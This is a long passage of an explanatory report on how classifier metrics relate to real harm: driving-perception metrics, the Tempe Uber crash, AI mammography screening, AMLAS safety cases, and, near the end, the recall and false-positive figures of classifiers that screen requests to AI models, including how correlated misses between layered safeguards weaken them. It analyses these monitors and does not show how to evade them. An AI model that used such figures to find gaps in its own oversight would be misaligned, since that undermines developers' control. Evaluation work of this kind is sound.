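Other metrics keep every object but give each a weight. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, base theirs partly on the time to collision (TTC), in seconds:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

The weight is 99% at one second, 50% at 2.5 seconds and 1% at four seconds. Pedestrians can change direction abruptly, so they get full weight within about 5 or 6 metres. The method multiplies each weight by the likely severity of a collision, and counts the worst miss in a scene 16 times so that many easy detections cannot cancel it out. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on the DeepAccident dataset and report that it identified dangerous errors that ordinary performance metrics missed.

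Kaul and colleagues account for how long an error lasts by calculating the braking rate *a* in every frame of the error. They report the highest value for a missed object. For a phantom object, they multiply the average by the duration to get the total speed the car would lose unnecessarily. One phantom about 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 26 km/h. In another recording, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the braking needed never exceeded 2.4 metres per second squared because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. A long run of misses is therefore most dangerous when the gap is closing quickly.

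### Measuring the effect on the planned path

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, took a different approach. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will drive over the next four seconds, given the map and the surrounding objects. To score a detector, they run this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much its predictions differ:

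PKL = Σ D( P(position | true objects) ‖ P(position | detected objects) )

The sum covers the future time steps, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. D is zero if the detector is perfect. Suppose the planner has a 90% probability of stopping when the detector is perfect. If missing a pedestrian lowers this to 10%, D is 1.76. If missing a parked car lowers it to 88%, D is 0.002.

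Philion and colleagues found that PKL penalised misses more when the missing vehicles were close or fast, although nobody had programmed it to. They also showed people pairs of flawed detections for 75 scenes, chosen so that PKL and a standard score differed on which was more dangerous. People's choices matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time. This is modest evidence, since the comments suggest that some participants had misunderstood the task, and what looks dangerous to an untrained viewer may not cause a crash.

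### Do these metrics rank detectors differently?

In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared nine detectors and found that two, PGD and BEVFusion, did well on standard scores but less well on a safety score the researchers designed. The standard scores were mAP, the average precision averaged over object classes, and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with measures of how accurately the detector places its boxes. The safety score penalises a box that leaves part of the object uncovered or places the object farther away than it is, because the car might then brake too late.

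Liao and colleagues compared a lidar-only detector that had help from roadside sensors with a detector that used only the vehicle's own camera and lidar. The first scored higher on ordinary mAP, 67% to 62%, but lower when they gave more weight to the near side of each object, 56% to 61%. In another experiment, they retrained a complete driving model with a similar weighting. Its NDS fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, but its collision rate also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%.

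A different ranking is an improvement only if it predicts crashes better. Two groups tested this by putting detectors into simulated cars and correlating each metric with the collisions that followed:

| Metric | Liao and colleagues | Schreier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| NDS | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| NDS combined with the safety score | 0.93 | not tested |
| Average precision weighted by closeness | not tested | 0.96 |
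| Average change in the planned path | not tested | 0.77 |

The second column comes from Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They expected weighting by closeness to help, because many collisions probably happen when a detector misses something directly ahead. The planner-based metric did worse than plain mAP. But they tested only 16 detectors (eight designs, each at two stages of training), so the gap between 0.90 and 0.96 could easily be chance. Liao and colleagues were testing their own metric, which is a reason to wait for independent replication.

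The main objection to planner-based metrics is that they measure the detector and one particular planner together. If the planner ignores people on the pavement, the metric does not penalise the detector for missing them. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that the planner in PKL is not given the car's route, so it may lack the information to choose a turn at an intersection. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes a rival metric and reports serious errors that PKL misses. Schreier and colleagues also used a single planner, and acknowledge that others might depend on different information. The braking formulas do not need a planner, but they assume a reaction time, a road surface and simple motion by other road users.

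The problem also affects tests of whole driving models on recorded data. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found that scores from these tests matched simulated driving even less well than earlier studies had reported, because small errors can build up once the model controls the car. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their metrics to find failures worth investigating, but not as a replacement for tests in which the car reacts to what it detects. The same advice seems right for all the metrics discussed here.

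### From a confusion matrix to a stopped car

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) model the car's reaction explicitly in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. In their example, a car drives along a row of cells towards a stretch of sidewalk that contains a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop just before the sidewalk if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise. They write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen.

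At each step the detector labels the sidewalk, and the controller treats the label as correct. The car follows a plan to stop if the label is "pedestrian", slows to a crawl if it is "object", and speeds up if it is "empty". Its speed can change by only one unit per step. The confusion matrix gives the probability of each label, and so the probability of each possible next position and speed. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called a model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that meet the requirement.

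For a real pedestrian, the invented detector reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with 2/15 and "empty" with 3/15. A car that never exceeds a speed of 1 can stop in one step, so only the last label matters and it stops 67% of the time. A car that starts at a speed of 10 has to slow down at every step. It needs nine labels in a row that are not "empty", then a correct one:

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895

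(The paper misplaces the decimal point and prints this as 0.895.) The same detector therefore stops the slow car two times in three but the fast car one time in 11.

This calculation assumes that the labels are independent. If the detector gave the same label throughout each approach, the fast car would also stop 67% of the time. Correlated errors made the runway sign system much worse, but they help here because a changing label makes the controller undo its own braking. The example also uses the same confusion matrix at every distance, although detectors usually do better close up.

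Badithela and colleagues use the model to question the common practice of maximising recall for safety. Here are two possible detectors for the slow car, built by their method. Precision is for a test set in which all three cases are equally common:

| | High recall | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 90% |
| Stops for a pedestrian | 90% | 60% |
| Does not stop when there is no pedestrian | 70% | 97% |

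No setting of recall and precision fully satisfies both requirements. If one approach in 100 involves a pedestrian, over 10,000 approaches the high-recall detector prevents 30 failures to stop and adds 2,640 needless stops. It is safer only if a failure to stop does more than 88 times as much harm as a needless stop, the same kind of comparison that sets a cost-weighted threshold. That may well be true on a quiet street, but it is less certain on a fast road, where a needless stop can cause a serious collision from behind.

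### The Tempe crash

A system whose labels kept changing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test vehicle, a Volvo SUV under automated control, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

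| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

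Each time the system changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and could not use it to predict her path. A constant wrong label would have preserved that record, but the system might still have gotten her path wrong, because it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Its design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

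Ordinary metrics would not show the class changing. A test of detection alone would count hits, and a test that also required the right class would count misses. A developer could catch the problem by counting class changes for each tracked object and checking where the system expects the object to be a few seconds later. There was time to act on a correct prediction. The SUV was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and by the braking formula it could have stopped in that distance by decelerating at about 3 metres per second squared.

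When the system finally recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to intervene, but she had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

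Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its class changes. The company said the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

### Harm from false alarms

The delay in Tempe shows that false alarms can cause harm even when the car does not react to them, because a developer who cannot trust the alarms may make the system wait for confirmation. At 43 mph, a car travels 19 metres during a one-second wait.

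Needless braking is a more direct danger. For one leading detector, most of the errors that PKL ranked as worst included false objects close to the car. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in automated mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking, so the figure shows only that rear-end collisions were common.

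In medicine, a false alarm can lead to weeks of worry and a biopsy or an operation that the patient did not need. The harm depends on the follow-up. A second scan that clears the patient does much less harm than surgery, so two tests with the same false positive rate can differ greatly in the harm they cause.

False alarms can also reduce the number of real cases that people act on. If staff respond to a share h of correct alarms, then

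effective recall = recall × h

Suppose one classifier has a recall of 95%, but it raises so many false alarms that nurses respond to only 60% of its alerts. Another has a recall of 85%, and nurses respond to 90% of its alerts. Nurses would then act on 57% of real cases with the first classifier and about 77% with the second. These response rates are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own. In one extreme case, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses complained, which reduced the alerts' effective recall to zero.

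### Cancers found between screenings

A trial can measure harm more directly by following people after the test. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast screening, and its final results appeared in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Jessie Gommers and colleagues, 2026). Besides measuring accuracy, the researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

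The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. According to The ASCO Post, the AI sorted scans for reading by either one radiologist or two. The trial therefore tested the AI and the radiologists together.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

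The cancer rates are from HealthDay (2026) and the specificity is from epocrates. Epocrates also reports that recall was 73.8% with standard reading and significantly higher with AI (p = 0.031). The AI reduced the radiologists' workload as well.

ecancer reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, which is more than the trial established. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A difference of 11 is small enough to be chance, and a rough 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 19% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was not worse by more than a set margin, and it succeeded. That is still a useful result, given the saving in radiologists' time.

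Interval cancers are worth counting separately because recall can rise without any benefit to patients. With standard reading, screening found about 262 cancers and missed 93. If a more sensitive method also found 60 slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms, recall would rise from 74% to 78%, but screening would still miss the same 93 cancers. The women with the 60 additional cancers might have unnecessary treatment, and their results would count as true positives in the confusion matrix.

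Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of harm too. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) notes that some developed after the scan, so no reader could have found them. Interval cancers also differ in how dangerous they are. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the rate of invasive interval cancers was 16% lower with AI. However, that comparison is based on even fewer cases than the overall one. Researchers would have to follow the women for much longer than two years to find out whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths.

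## How do metrics enter a safety case?

In a safety case, engineers write a metric into a requirement, such as a minimum recall, and later cite a measured value as evidence that the classifier meets it. AMLAS, the York method for building a safety argument alongside a machine-learned component, puts several steps between the requirement and the evidence, and each step needs its own justification.

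### The six stages of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues work through the stages with their stop-sign detector:

| Stage | What the developer does | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | States what the component must do for the car to be safe | Detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in under 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
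| 2. Requirements | Translates this into metrics | A mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, across the stated range of rain, fog, glare and damage |
| 3. Data | Justifies the images for training and testing | Equal numbers of each kind of sign, with random checks of the labels |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and selects one | Choose the candidate with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms |
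| 5. Verification | Tests the selected model on unused data | Measure mAP on difficult images and find how much fog the model tolerates |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model in the real system and monitors it | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

The stage 1 requirement does not depend on machine learning. Developers might set it by asking how many stop signs a careful and competent human driver misses per 1,000 miles. They can then use the number of signs on the route, the frame rate and the braking distance to work out how many frames of each sign the detector must get right.

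The example is weakest at stage 2, which introduces the metric. A single mAP figure replaces three separate requirements, because mAP reflects recall, precision and the position of the box. But suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms and never finds the other 10%. Its average precision is 0.90, which meets the stage 2 requirement, but no decision threshold can give it the 95% recall required at stage 1.

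The position requirement has a similar problem. If the car judged distance from the size of the box, a box 10% too small in each direction would make a sign 80 metres away seem almost 89 metres away. That error is more than seven times the permitted 1.2 metres, but the box still has an intersection over union of 0.81 and would normally count as a hit.

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a single value can rarely define safe performance, and they require the developer to show that the mAP limit satisfies all three original requirements. They also list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question. In this example, keeping separate limits on recall, false alarms per frame and position error would be simpler.

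In stage 3, the developer argues that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. To be complete, the data must include images of every combination of operating conditions that can occur. The six features that describe these conditions in the example have 1,728 possible combinations. Showing a recall of 95% with 95% confidence for each combination would take at least 59 independent signs per combination, or about 102,000 signs if all of them can occur. If the images are balanced, precision measured on them will not match precision on a road where some signs are much rarer than others.

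The test result becomes evidence in stage 5. AMLAS presents the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram for safety cases. The result directly supports only the claim that the model meets the requirement on the test data. To conclude that the model meets the requirement in use, the developer also has to support these claims:

- The people who verified the model worked independently of those who developed it.
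- The test data are sufficient to check the intent of the requirement in the operating context.
- The test platform is sufficiently similar to the one in the car.

In an illustrative plot, the detector's mAP falls below 0.90 once artificial fog exceeds a strength of 0.5. If the car will never drive in fog that thick and the artificial fog resembles real fog, the plot supports the robustness claim. For small changes to an image, developers can sometimes add a mathematical proof. For example, a tool called DeepCert can prove that fog below a certain strength does not change the model's output on any image in the verification set, but the proof does not cover other images.

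In Stage 6, developers can discover hazards that the metric never covered. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers discovered a new hazardous condition during deployment, a "true positive classification but under-annotated tissue map". The system correctly reported cancer, which a confusion matrix would count as a success, but it marked too little of the tissue.

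### A complete example: SMIRK

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present what they believe is the first complete AMLAS safety case by people other than the method's inventors. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car will reach within four seconds, a YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly filter, then rejects objects that look unlike the training images. The car brakes only if the detector reports a pedestrian and the filter accepts it.

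The operating conditions are deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues identify two hazards. The more severe is missing a pedestrian, though the driver can still brake. The other is braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which can also be fatal and which the driver has almost no chance to counteract.

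They tested SMIRK on 208,884 verification images, 158,066 of them within 80 metres:

| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% misses within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

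Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the filter meets all the requirements. However, they tested the last requirement against a limit of 3%, although as written it requires 99% of sequences to be acceptable. Under the written limit, neither version meets every requirement, because the detector alone has too many false positives and the detector with the filter has too few acceptable sequences.

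The filter is necessary because the decision threshold did not reliably reject new kinds of objects. Borg and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.448 to meet the false-positive limit on development images, where the only objects other than people were cylinders. The verification images contained cubes and pyramids, and the detector mistook some of the pyramids for people.

Adding the filter removed 307 false positives within 80 metres but caused 2,762 more misses, all within 50 metres. About 92% of the extra misses were images of one figure, a construction worker, whose miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. The development images had shown only a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a businessman, so the filter apparently treated the worker as unfamiliar. These misses are particularly dangerous because SMIRK is designed to keep ignoring any object that the filter has rejected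 once, so an error in a single frame can make it ignore a pedestrian for the whole encounter.

The "accuracy" in the table is also an unusual metric, the number of detected pedestrians divided by the number of all images, including 5,880 that contain no pedestrian. A perfect detector would therefore score only 96.3%. Recall within 80 metres was 99.9% without the filter and 98.0% with it. On this test set, the 93% target corresponds to a recall of about 96.6%. If half of the images had contained no pedestrian, no detector could have met the target.

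The number of images makes the test look larger than it is. All the verification images of people show the same three computer-generated figures. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their negative examples have little variety, and a false positive rate measured on cubes and pyramids is weak evidence of the rate for dogs or rubbish bins. Some of the false positives are harmless. A bounding box that fits a distant child badly counts as a false positive, although braking would be correct if the child were in the car's path.

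Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in the simulator. SMIRK never braked for the geometric shapes. In all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, it started braking at the first possible moment, and in 23 of them it avoided a collision. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead and the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before hitting them. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. This is odd, because about a second of hard braking should have slowed the car considerably. Better recall could not have prevented either collision, since SMIRK had already braked as early as it could. Both scenarios met the test's pass criterion, which required only that SMIRK start to brake.

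### A target copied from an example

Borg and colleagues took the 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and say they then validated it empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and later through system tests. This shows that SMIRK can reach 93%, but not that 93% is enough. The detector in the system tests was much better than its target, so those tests provide little evidence of how a car would behave with a detector that barely met the target.

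AMLAS describes a suitable check: simulating a system that meets the machine-learning requirements and observing what happens. For SMIRK, engineers could rerun the 25 scenarios while deleting detections until the score falls to exactly 93%. They would have to try several patterns of misses. If the detector misses 7% of frames at random, it will miss the first two frames of an encounter only about once in 200 encounters, and the car will usually brake almost on time. If it misses the same 7% of people in every frame, the car will never brake for them.

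The five-image requirement rules out the second of these detectors, so the discrepancy between 1% and 3% matters more than the origin of the 93%. A limit of 3% could allow SMIRK to miss nearly 3% of pedestrians for the entire approach. The results for the construction worker suggest that the measured 2.3% is not spread harmlessly over many encounters.

A borrowed target leaves a gap in the argument at stage 2, where the developer has to show that the metric requirements are a valid translation of the safety requirement. It does not make SMIRK unsafe. The developers could close the gap by calculating, from the car's speed and braking distance, how many consecutive frames it can safely miss. They could then set the limit at that number and check the existing results against it.

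### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Even with a well-chosen target, a reviewer still has to decide how much to trust the measured value. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, try to express this trust as a number. They trained a classifier on German traffic signs and tested it on 480 construction signs, of which it caught 470, for a recall of 98%. (The four counts in their confusion matrix add up to ten more than the stated size of the test set, but this does not affect recall.)

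Their method uses subjective logic, as CUBICS does. An opinion about a claim consists of three numbers that add up to 1. Belief is the weight of evidence for the claim, disbelief is the weight against it, and uncertainty is the weight not yet committed to either. With r successes and s failures,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence. For the construction signs, belief is 470/482 = 0.975, disbelief is 0.021 and uncertainty is 0.004. Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution over the true recall, which widens as uncertainty grows. Herd and Burton take the lower bound of 95.6% from the distribution for the construction signs.

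The next step is discounting, which reduces trust in a result when there is doubt about something it depends on. Let t be the belief that the supporting condition holds:

discounted belief = t × belief

discounted disbelief = t × disbelief

Whatever remains becomes uncertainty. Herd and Burton first discount recall for calibration, using the Brier score to obtain t = 0.995. They then discount it for data coverage, the share of combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, that appear in the dataset. They did not measure coverage but tried a range of values:

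| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Lower bound on recall | Equivalent number of test signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 95.6% | 480 |
| Calibration as well | 0.970 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 94% | about 220 |
| Calibration and 99% coverage | 0.960 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 91% | about 100 |
| Calibration and 90% coverage | 0.873 | 0.019 | 0.108 | 70% | about 17 |

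The last column follows from the uncertainty formula. A 10% gap in coverage increases uncertainty as much as cutting the test set from 480 signs to about 17.

Herd and Burton label their intervals as 95%, but the numbers match 99% intervals. At 95%, the first two lower bounds would be about 96.2% and 95%.

### Does the number mean anything?

Herd and Burton concede that further empirical work is needed to establish how well their distributions capture the statistical uncertainty. Researchers could test this by calculating recall bounds for many classifiers, measuring each classifier's recall on a large new dataset, and counting how often the bounds hold.

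The calibration discount has two likely problems. Herd and Burton justify it by saying that poor calibration can cause misclassifications and so bias recall, but the 10 misses already include any such misclassifications in the test. If a developer halved all of the classifier's probabilities and the decision threshold, calibration would change but every label and the measured recall would stay the same. Discounting also raises the upper bound on recall, from 99.1% to 99.4% in the calibration step, so worse calibration makes a very high recall look more plausible.

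The coverage discount is also hard to interpret, because the lower bound of 70% does not correspond to any stated assumption about the road. If the missing conditions accounted for 10% of construction signs and the classifier missed all of those signs, its recall would still be about 88%. Recall could be lower if the missing conditions were more common, but the coverage figure counts combinations of conditions and does not measure how often each occurs on the road.

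The calculation is still useful as a warning. It requires a developer to list what a recall figure depends on, and it shows that more test images cannot make up for missing conditions. The lower bound from sample size alone has a sound basis, and the binomial bound gives almost the same answer without subjective logic.

### Updating confidence during operation

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to systems in use. It relies on safety performance indicators from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement violates the threshold, the claim is in doubt. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, give early warning, while lagging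 indicators count outcomes such as accidents.

One example is a detector for traffic cones at construction sites. Before deployment, it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall of 95.7%. In a simulated drive, a monitor checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

An ordinary Bayesian update would hardly respond to a problem, because adding eight good frames and two bad ones to the 2,440 earlier results would leave the estimate at about 95.6%. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore use a rule that first adds the new evidence to the old, which reduces uncertainty, and then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief in proportion to the violations. In one simulated scene, where some cones probably hid others, belief fell immediately and recovered slowly. Belief rose gradually during a stretch without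 violations, and much uncertainty remained after a short night drive.

This behaviour suits an alarm, but it makes the confidence figure harder to interpret because the rule deliberately departs from Bayesian probability. The result is no longer the probability that the claim is true given the data. The choice of indicator can also mislead. If the detector missed 40% of the cones in every frame, its recall would fall to 60%, but there would be no violations, and confidence in a claim based on 95.7% recall would rise.

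So far, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues have demonstrated the method only in simulation, where every cone's position is known. A car on a real road would need another way to detect which cones it had missed. The researchers also assume that successive groups of ten frames are independent, which is doubtful for frames of the same construction site. They plan to relax this assumption.

### Arguing without a confidence figure

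Engineers can also record their doubts in words by listing the defeaters of each claim (reasons to doubt it) and explaining how they have answered each one. The drawback, as Herd, Heinemann and colleagues point out, is that a defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. In such an argument, months of driving without a violation strengthen the case only when experts review it and judge it stronger.

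As a compromise, some researchers count defeaters. Herd and Burton describe a method in which a claim with five known defeaters, three of them eliminated, has a confidence of 3/5. This isn't a 60% probability that the claim is true. The score also depends on how many defeaters people thought of, so a team that listed only the three it could eliminate would score 3/3.

For the construction signs, a reviewer would probably learn more from a binomial bound and a written list of gaps than from a combined figure of 70%. The developer can use an entry such as "no images of these signs in snow" to decide which images to collect, or which weather to exclude from the operating conditions. The written approach depends heavily on the reviewers' expertise and independence, but so does the numerical one, since somebody has to choose the conditions, discounts and thresholds.

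### What standards ask for

Under the 2023 edition of UL 4600, an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on factual, objective data. The standard also distinguishes safety performance indicators from ordinary performance indicators. A developer's recall figure therefore becomes a safety performance indicator only once the developer sets a threshold for it and links it to a claim in the safety case.

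ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), the specification for AI safety in road vehicles, drew on AMLAS. Developers who follow it derive the requirements for an AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, and it does not prescribe a minimum recall. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) describes how to assess and report classifier performance so that other people can compare the results, but it does not set a threshold for acceptable performance.

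In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define performance metrics and to give a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning how well the model will perform on data it has not seen. A test score alone would not meet that objective, however high it was.

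## How are classifiers that guard AI models judged?

Developers of large AI models use classifiers to screen users' requests and the models' answers. If a classifier detects a request for help with a biological weapon, for example, the system blocks the request or withholds the answer. The metrics are the same as for a tumour classifier, but some users who send harmful requests want those requests to go undetected, and they can try repeatedly.

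### Published figures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports on the safety of a product that can browse the web and run programs for users. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took precautions as if it could. OpenAI claims that with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" through the routes it analysed.

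Classifiers are one part of the evidence for this claim. The company also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it bans users who keep making them. The screening has two stages. A fast topical classifier decides whether a message concerns biology, and if it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI tested each stage separately:

| | Topical classifier | Reasoning monitor |
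|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from everything else | Separate dangerous help from other biology |
| Test set | Messages and answers typical of ordinary traffic | Cases that an earlier version missed, and borderline cases |
| Labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recalls does not give the share of dangerous requests that the system catches, because the figures describe different tasks. The 96.0% is the share of all biology content that the first stage passes on, and most of that content is harmless. The 83.8% comes from deliberately difficult cases, so it may well understate recall on more typical dangerous requests. The monitor's precision depends on the share of dangerous cases in the test set, which OpenAI does not give.

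The company also does not report the number of test cases, the false positive rates or any confidence intervals for these classifiers. A recall of 83.8% could come from 83 hits in 99 cases, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 90%. It could also come from 830 hits in 990 cases, which would narrow the interval to about 81% to 86%.

In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that its whole screening system has a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The test set mixes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by the company's investigators and synthetic examples. Subject experts and employees checked the examples. OpenAI does not give a precision or false positive rate with these figures, so a reader cannot tell how many harmless conversations the system blocks to achieve this recall. OpenAI also states that its new cyber safeguards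 block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. The increase could come from catching more attacks, from more false alarms, or from both.

The public card summarises an internal report, and OpenAI says some of the report's details could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold examples of missed requests, but a much weaker reason to withhold a false positive rate or the size of a test set.

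OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an outside test with both kinds of error. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, sent the models requests that it thought they should refuse, along with benign ones:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra lets through about half as many harmful requests but wrongly refuses nearly five times as many benign ones. With only one operating point for each system, a reader can't tell how much of the change comes from better screening and how much from a stricter threshold.

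GPT-5.6 has a biology recall of 94.8% on OpenAI's test and 66.2% on SecureBio's. The two tests include different requests and may define harmful requests differently. SecureBio's test also covers the model's own refusals, and SecureBio noted that the answers it did not count as refusals varied substantially in risk. Both figures could therefore be correct, and the gap shows how much recall depends on who decides what counts as a positive.

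Anthropic's researchers emphasise other measures, including how often a classifier flags real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers that guard the company's Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In shadow mode on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The previous generation flagged 0.38%.

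This flag rate can be measured without labels, and if nearly all traffic is harmless, it means the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. But it doesn't measure recall, and precision could still be low because harmful requests are so rare.

An average false-positive rate over all traffic can also hide a much higher rate for a few users, such as professional chemists. The first version of the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder scientific questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) attributes the difference mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical content and reports that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors.

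### Two stages

Two-stage screening saves money because the expensive classifier runs only on what the cheap one flags. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. At those rates, the developer would spend about 30p on the second stage for every £1 spent on the first. Many false alarms are also acceptable at the first stage, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

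Suppose stage one has a recall of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.02, while stage two has 0.95 and 0.01. The system blocks a request only if both stages flag it. If their errors are independent within each class, then

combined recall = 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931

combined false positive rate = 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

Among a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the two stages together would catch about 93 of the harmful ones and wrongly block about 200 others. Stage two alone would catch 95 but wrongly block about 10,000. Adding the first stage therefore misses two more harmful requests but prevents about 9,800 false alarms.

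The independence assumption matters more for the false positive rate than for recall. If stage two misses every case that stage one misses, the combined recall is 0.95, slightly higher than with independent errors, because the misses overlap. But if stage one flags every harmless request that stage two flags, the combined false positive rate is 0.01, which is 50 times the calculated rate. This could easily happen if both stages react to the same technical vocabulary.

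Shared misses are much more dangerous when either layer can block a request by itself, as when a model is trained to refuse and a separate classifier screens its answers. With the same two recalls and independent errors, both layers would miss 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of harmful requests. If the second layer missed everything the first one missed, the share would be 0.02, which is 20 times as high. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" these safeguards.

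The GPT-5.6 figures suggest that some layers still share many misses. OpenAI gives separate recalls for screening prompts and for screening the model's output. The overall recall is higher than either, so it presumably counts a conversation as caught if the system flags the prompt or the output. The last row shows what independent misses would give:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
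| Recall on output | 89.7% | 79.8% |
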